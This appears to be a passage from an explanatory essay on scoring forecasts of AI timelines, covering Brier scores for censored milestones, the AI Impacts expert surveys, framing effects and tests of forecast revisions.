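All these methods assume that the evaluation date is independent of the outcomes. Choosing the date in advance satisfies this assumption, but publishing an evaluation just after a burst of breakthroughs would bias it, as would dropping milestones that nobody tests any more because AI systems did badly on them. Some milestones may never be reached, in which case a model that gives every milestone a finite waiting time is wrong.

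### Scoring the probability of "by now"

If forecasters gave probabilities for several dates, evaluators can check whether AI has reached each milestone and calculate the Brier score of the probability that the forecaster gave for today's date. Evaluators don't need a model of waiting times to do this, and milestones that AI hasn't reached count as much as the others.

A single date uses only one point of each forecast. To use more of it, the evaluator can add up the scores for every year t up to the present year T:

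Σ [F(t) − 1(reached by t)]², for t = 1 to T,

where F(t) is the stated probability that the milestone arrives by year t. This is the continuous ranked probability score cut off at the present, and it is still a proper score. The yearly scores for one milestone are closely related, however, so five years of scores don't amount to five outcomes.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked 352 AI researchers when 32 milestones would become feasible, from transcribing speech to writing a top-40 hit. Some respondents gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023.

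He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about 9. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, and he compared this with the scores of several altered versions:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.21 |
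| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| Forecasts reassigned to other milestones at random | 0.31 |

(Levermore's summary and his main text give the two scores for a factor of 1.5 in opposite orders.)

Assigning every milestone a probability of 31%, equal to the share that AI had reached, would have scored 0.215. Knowing which milestones would come first therefore improved the score by only about 12%.

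The random version is a permutation test with a single, somewhat unlucky shuffle. Levermore's counts imply that the average score across all shuffles would be about 0.27, and that about 3% of shuffles would score 0.19 or better. If the milestones were independent, this would be fairly good evidence that the researchers knew something about the order in which the milestones would arrive.

Levermore rounded most probabilities down. If the researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted this as 10%, although the true figure at the time of scoring must have been higher. The rounded probabilities were 10% for 24 milestones, 50% for seven and 90% for one. They add up to 6.8 expected arrivals, compared with his unrounded estimate of 9, so rounding accounts for most of the researchers' apparent underestimate of progress. He thinks his shortcuts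 made the Brier score roughly 5–10% worse, so the correct score would be about 0.17 or 0.18.

Rounding also affects the comparison with later dates. Suppose a forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance within five years. Multiplying the forecast times by 1.2 moves this to six years, just beyond the date he scored, and the rounded probability drops from 50% to 10%. If AI reached the milestone, the forecast's score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.81, even though the forecast hardly changed. The scores therefore make the researchers' judgment of the pace of progress look more precise than it was.

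The outcomes are also uncertain. The survey called a milestone feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, achieve it in less than a year. Nobody outside a lab can observe this, so Levermore counted only public results. His count of 10 is probably too low, because labs may have been able to do things they never attempted or announced. February 2023 was 6.5 years after the survey, but he scored the forecasts for 5.5 years to allow for the year a lab might need. He also wrote a justification for each judgement and invited readers to correct him.

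His own 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. If the true number was 7, the researchers had expected too much progress, and if it was 15, they had expected too little.

### The wording changes the forecast

Some respondents got a different version of the question, which named a number of years and asked for a probability. The median respondent asked for a number of years said AI would have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-40 hit in 10 years. The median respondent asked for a probability said the chance within 10 years was 27.5%. If AI had reached the milestone by then, the Brier scores would be 0.25 for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. If it hadn't, they would be 0.25 and 0.08.

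*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. Those who named a date expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and those who named a probability expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The effect may not hold for every milestone. Levermore looked at ten questions from 2016 and found that naming a probability gave a later forecast in five, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two.

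The 2016 survey can now be used to help decide between the versions. Its fixed periods were 10, 20 and 50 years, and the first ended in the summer of 2026. Evaluators can score the 10-year probabilities without rounding, then compare them with the other version's answers for the same milestones. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain any large gap.

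Forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even more. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption when asked about occupations, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Respondents also had to think about specific jobs before answering the occupation question.

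The forecast also depends on how an analyst combines the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data, combining the two questions and taking the median respondent. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Earlier analyses had averaged the probabilities instead. When asked about automating all occupations within ten years, respondents gave an average probability of 6% but a median of 0%. If all occupations were automated in that time, the median forecast would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

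To score a forecast at a date the survey didn't ask about, such as today, an evaluator also has to fit a curve to each person's three answers. AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, which has two parameters and so can't always pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that a more flexible curve made little difference to the combined forecast, but errors of this size matter when scoring individuals.

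### Forecasts of general AI

Censoring methods also work for forecasts of AGI, but we can learn almost nothing from them so far. Suppose one forecaster gave a 3% chance of AGI by 2026 and another gave 8%. If we agree that it hasn't arrived, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.0064. Only forecasters who were confident that AGI would have arrived by now have clearly failed.

People may disagree about when AGI has arrived. Sempere reports that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" in forecasting questions. The 2022 existential risk tournament avoided choosing a definition by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030. The question has a clear outcome, but answering it partly requires forecasting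 Bostrom's opinions.

Until the forecast dates arrive, evaluators who want to know whose timelines to trust have to use indirect evidence. They can check intermediate milestones, look at the forecasters' records on short-term questions, or test whether the forecasters revised their timelines rationally over time.

### Agreeing on milestones but not on their meaning

Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 60% chance that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028. Ana thinks AGI by 2035 is 80% likely if this happens and 20% likely otherwise, so her overall probability is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. Ben thinks it is 15% likely if this happens and 10% likely otherwise, so his overall probability is 13%.

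If AI reaches the milestone, Ana and Ben both get a Brier score of 0.16, and their AGI forecasts move further apart, to 80% and 15%. Evaluators can't learn from this who is right about AGI, because both gave the milestone the same probability. They can learn only from milestones on which the two disagree, and only if that disagreement has the same cause as their disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

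Near-term milestones often don't help much to show which forecasters are more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would be those that take people 3 to 3.5 hours. But their median dates for AI reaching eight-hour tasks were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The 2026 result will hardly help to decide between these dates.

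The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They expected the length to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months. But they expected the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours, to take until about 2030. Either they expected a sharp slowdown or, as in the AI Impacts surveys, people answer differently when asked for a date than when given one.

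### What is known about long-range forecasts

Short-run accuracy is a useful guide to long-run judgement only if both depend on the same abilities. Sempere gives reasons to doubt that they do. Forecasters learn from feedback, which takes decades to arrive for long-range questions. In the meantime, they may pick up habits that work well over months but badly over decades, such as expecting things to change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks, but that doesn't show which beliefs were right.

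Evidence on whether forecasts are less accurate further ahead is mixed. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal forecasting site, made between a day and ten years before the answer was known. When all forecasts were pooled, accuracy was almost unrelated to how far ahead they were made, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.02 between that distance and the Brier score. On any one question, however, later forecasts were generally more accurate.

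One likely explanation is that people ask easier questions about the distant future. If so, only comparisons between forecasts on the same question show the true effect of distance. Selection may also contribute, because niplav left out unresolved questions. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as "yes" early but usually can't resolve as "no" until 2040. niplav also tried to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method, so these data can't determine that distance.

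Political forecasting offers longer records. Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had declined towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. He saw no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and some lucky hits. But Sempere reports that in a 2023 study of slow-changing political variables by Tetlock and colleagues, experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07.

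The Brier score of 0.07 is weak evidence of knowledge, because slow-changing variables are easy to score well on. If 7.6% of the events happened, someone who said 7.6% every time would also have scored 0.07. A better sign of knowledge is that specialists in the study beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at forecasting changes to national borders. AI is probably a harder case than either, because the forecasts that matter most are about rapid change.

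In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared published predictions of human-level AI and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. People still cite this result. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says that surveys of AI experts have a poor track record, and the article mentions a 2012 study in which experts were no more accurate than the public.

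Armstrong and Sotala could compare predicted dates for human-level AI with one another, but they couldn't test the predictions' accuracy because human-level AI hadn't arrived. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that a spreadsheet error had produced their result that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data set didn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

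Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite selection bias from milestones. We can check only the predictions whose dates have passed, and those were all too early, because human-level AI has not arrived. A long list of failed predictions is therefore not evidence that predictions in general are too early, because the list would look the same if most forecasters had correctly named dates that are still to come.

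### Testing revisions

A rational forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and expects next year's news to move this to either 60% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, the average is 40%, which matches the current forecast. If a rise to 60% is three times as likely as a fall to 20%, the average is 50%, and the forecaster should already say 50%. If an evaluator could have predicted a forecaster's revisions from earlier ones, that suggests the forecaster was slow to use the evidence.

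Forecasts can also move too much. For a rational forecaster who starts at p and later reaches q, the squared revisions should add up, on average over many questions, to

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).

A forecaster who moves from 40% to 60%, then to 30% and back to 40%, has squared revisions of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.14. The formula gives 0 because the forecaster ended up no more certain than at the start. One such path proves little, but many of them would show that the forecaster overreacts to news.

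Forecasts of dates need more care, because we usually see revisions only while the event hasn't happened. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected wait is 20 years. If a year passes without the event, the expected wait is still 20 years, so the expected date moves one year later. If the event happens in that first year, the date comes 19 years earlier than expected. The average revision is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. But until the event happens, a rational forecaster's expected date should drift later unless there is news. Most timelines report medians, and revisions to a median needn't average exactly zero even when the forecaster is rational.

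The AI Impacts surveys provide four sets of dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest survey. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, so an evaluator should date the forecasts to 2024.

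The forecast date for all tasks moved earlier three times in a row, by 1, 13 and 5 years. If the forecasts were rational, it should have drifted later, if anything. But a t-test on the three revisions gives a p-value of about 0.21, so they could easily be due to chance. The forecast date for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, although the question is nearly the same. The surveys therefore don't show a steady tendency to revise in one direction.

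Changes in a forecast are best measured in calendar dates. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, falling from 45 years to 37. Six of those years had passed between the two forecasts, so the predicted date had moved by only two years, from 2061 to 2059. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved 2059 to 2060, so half of the two-year shift came from the analysis.

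Different people also answered each survey. The 2022 survey invited authors from two publication venues and the 2023 survey from six, though Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from the change. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so a change in who answers could move the combined date without anyone changing their mind. It is better to ask the same people again, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did in a 2019 survey, which gave a panel sample the 2016 form of the question so that the answers could be compared.

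Counting revisions across many questions doesn't add much evidence either, because the same events can affect them all. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 narrower milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. This would be statistically significant if the revisions were independent, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and could have affected all 32.

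Forecasts based on Metaculus's definitions of AGI moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that they shortened from 50 years to five, counted from 2025. These two figures aren't enough to test whether the forecasters were slow to learn, though the shift makes it look that way. An evaluator needs the probability for a fixed year at regular intervals, from similar groups of forecasters and under unchanged resolution rules. Even a rational forecaster's estimates can move in one direction for years if the news keeps being surprising. People are also more likely to examine a series for drift after they have seen it drift.

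Sarma and colleagues consider the shift more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. But forecasters using each method saw the same new AI systems.
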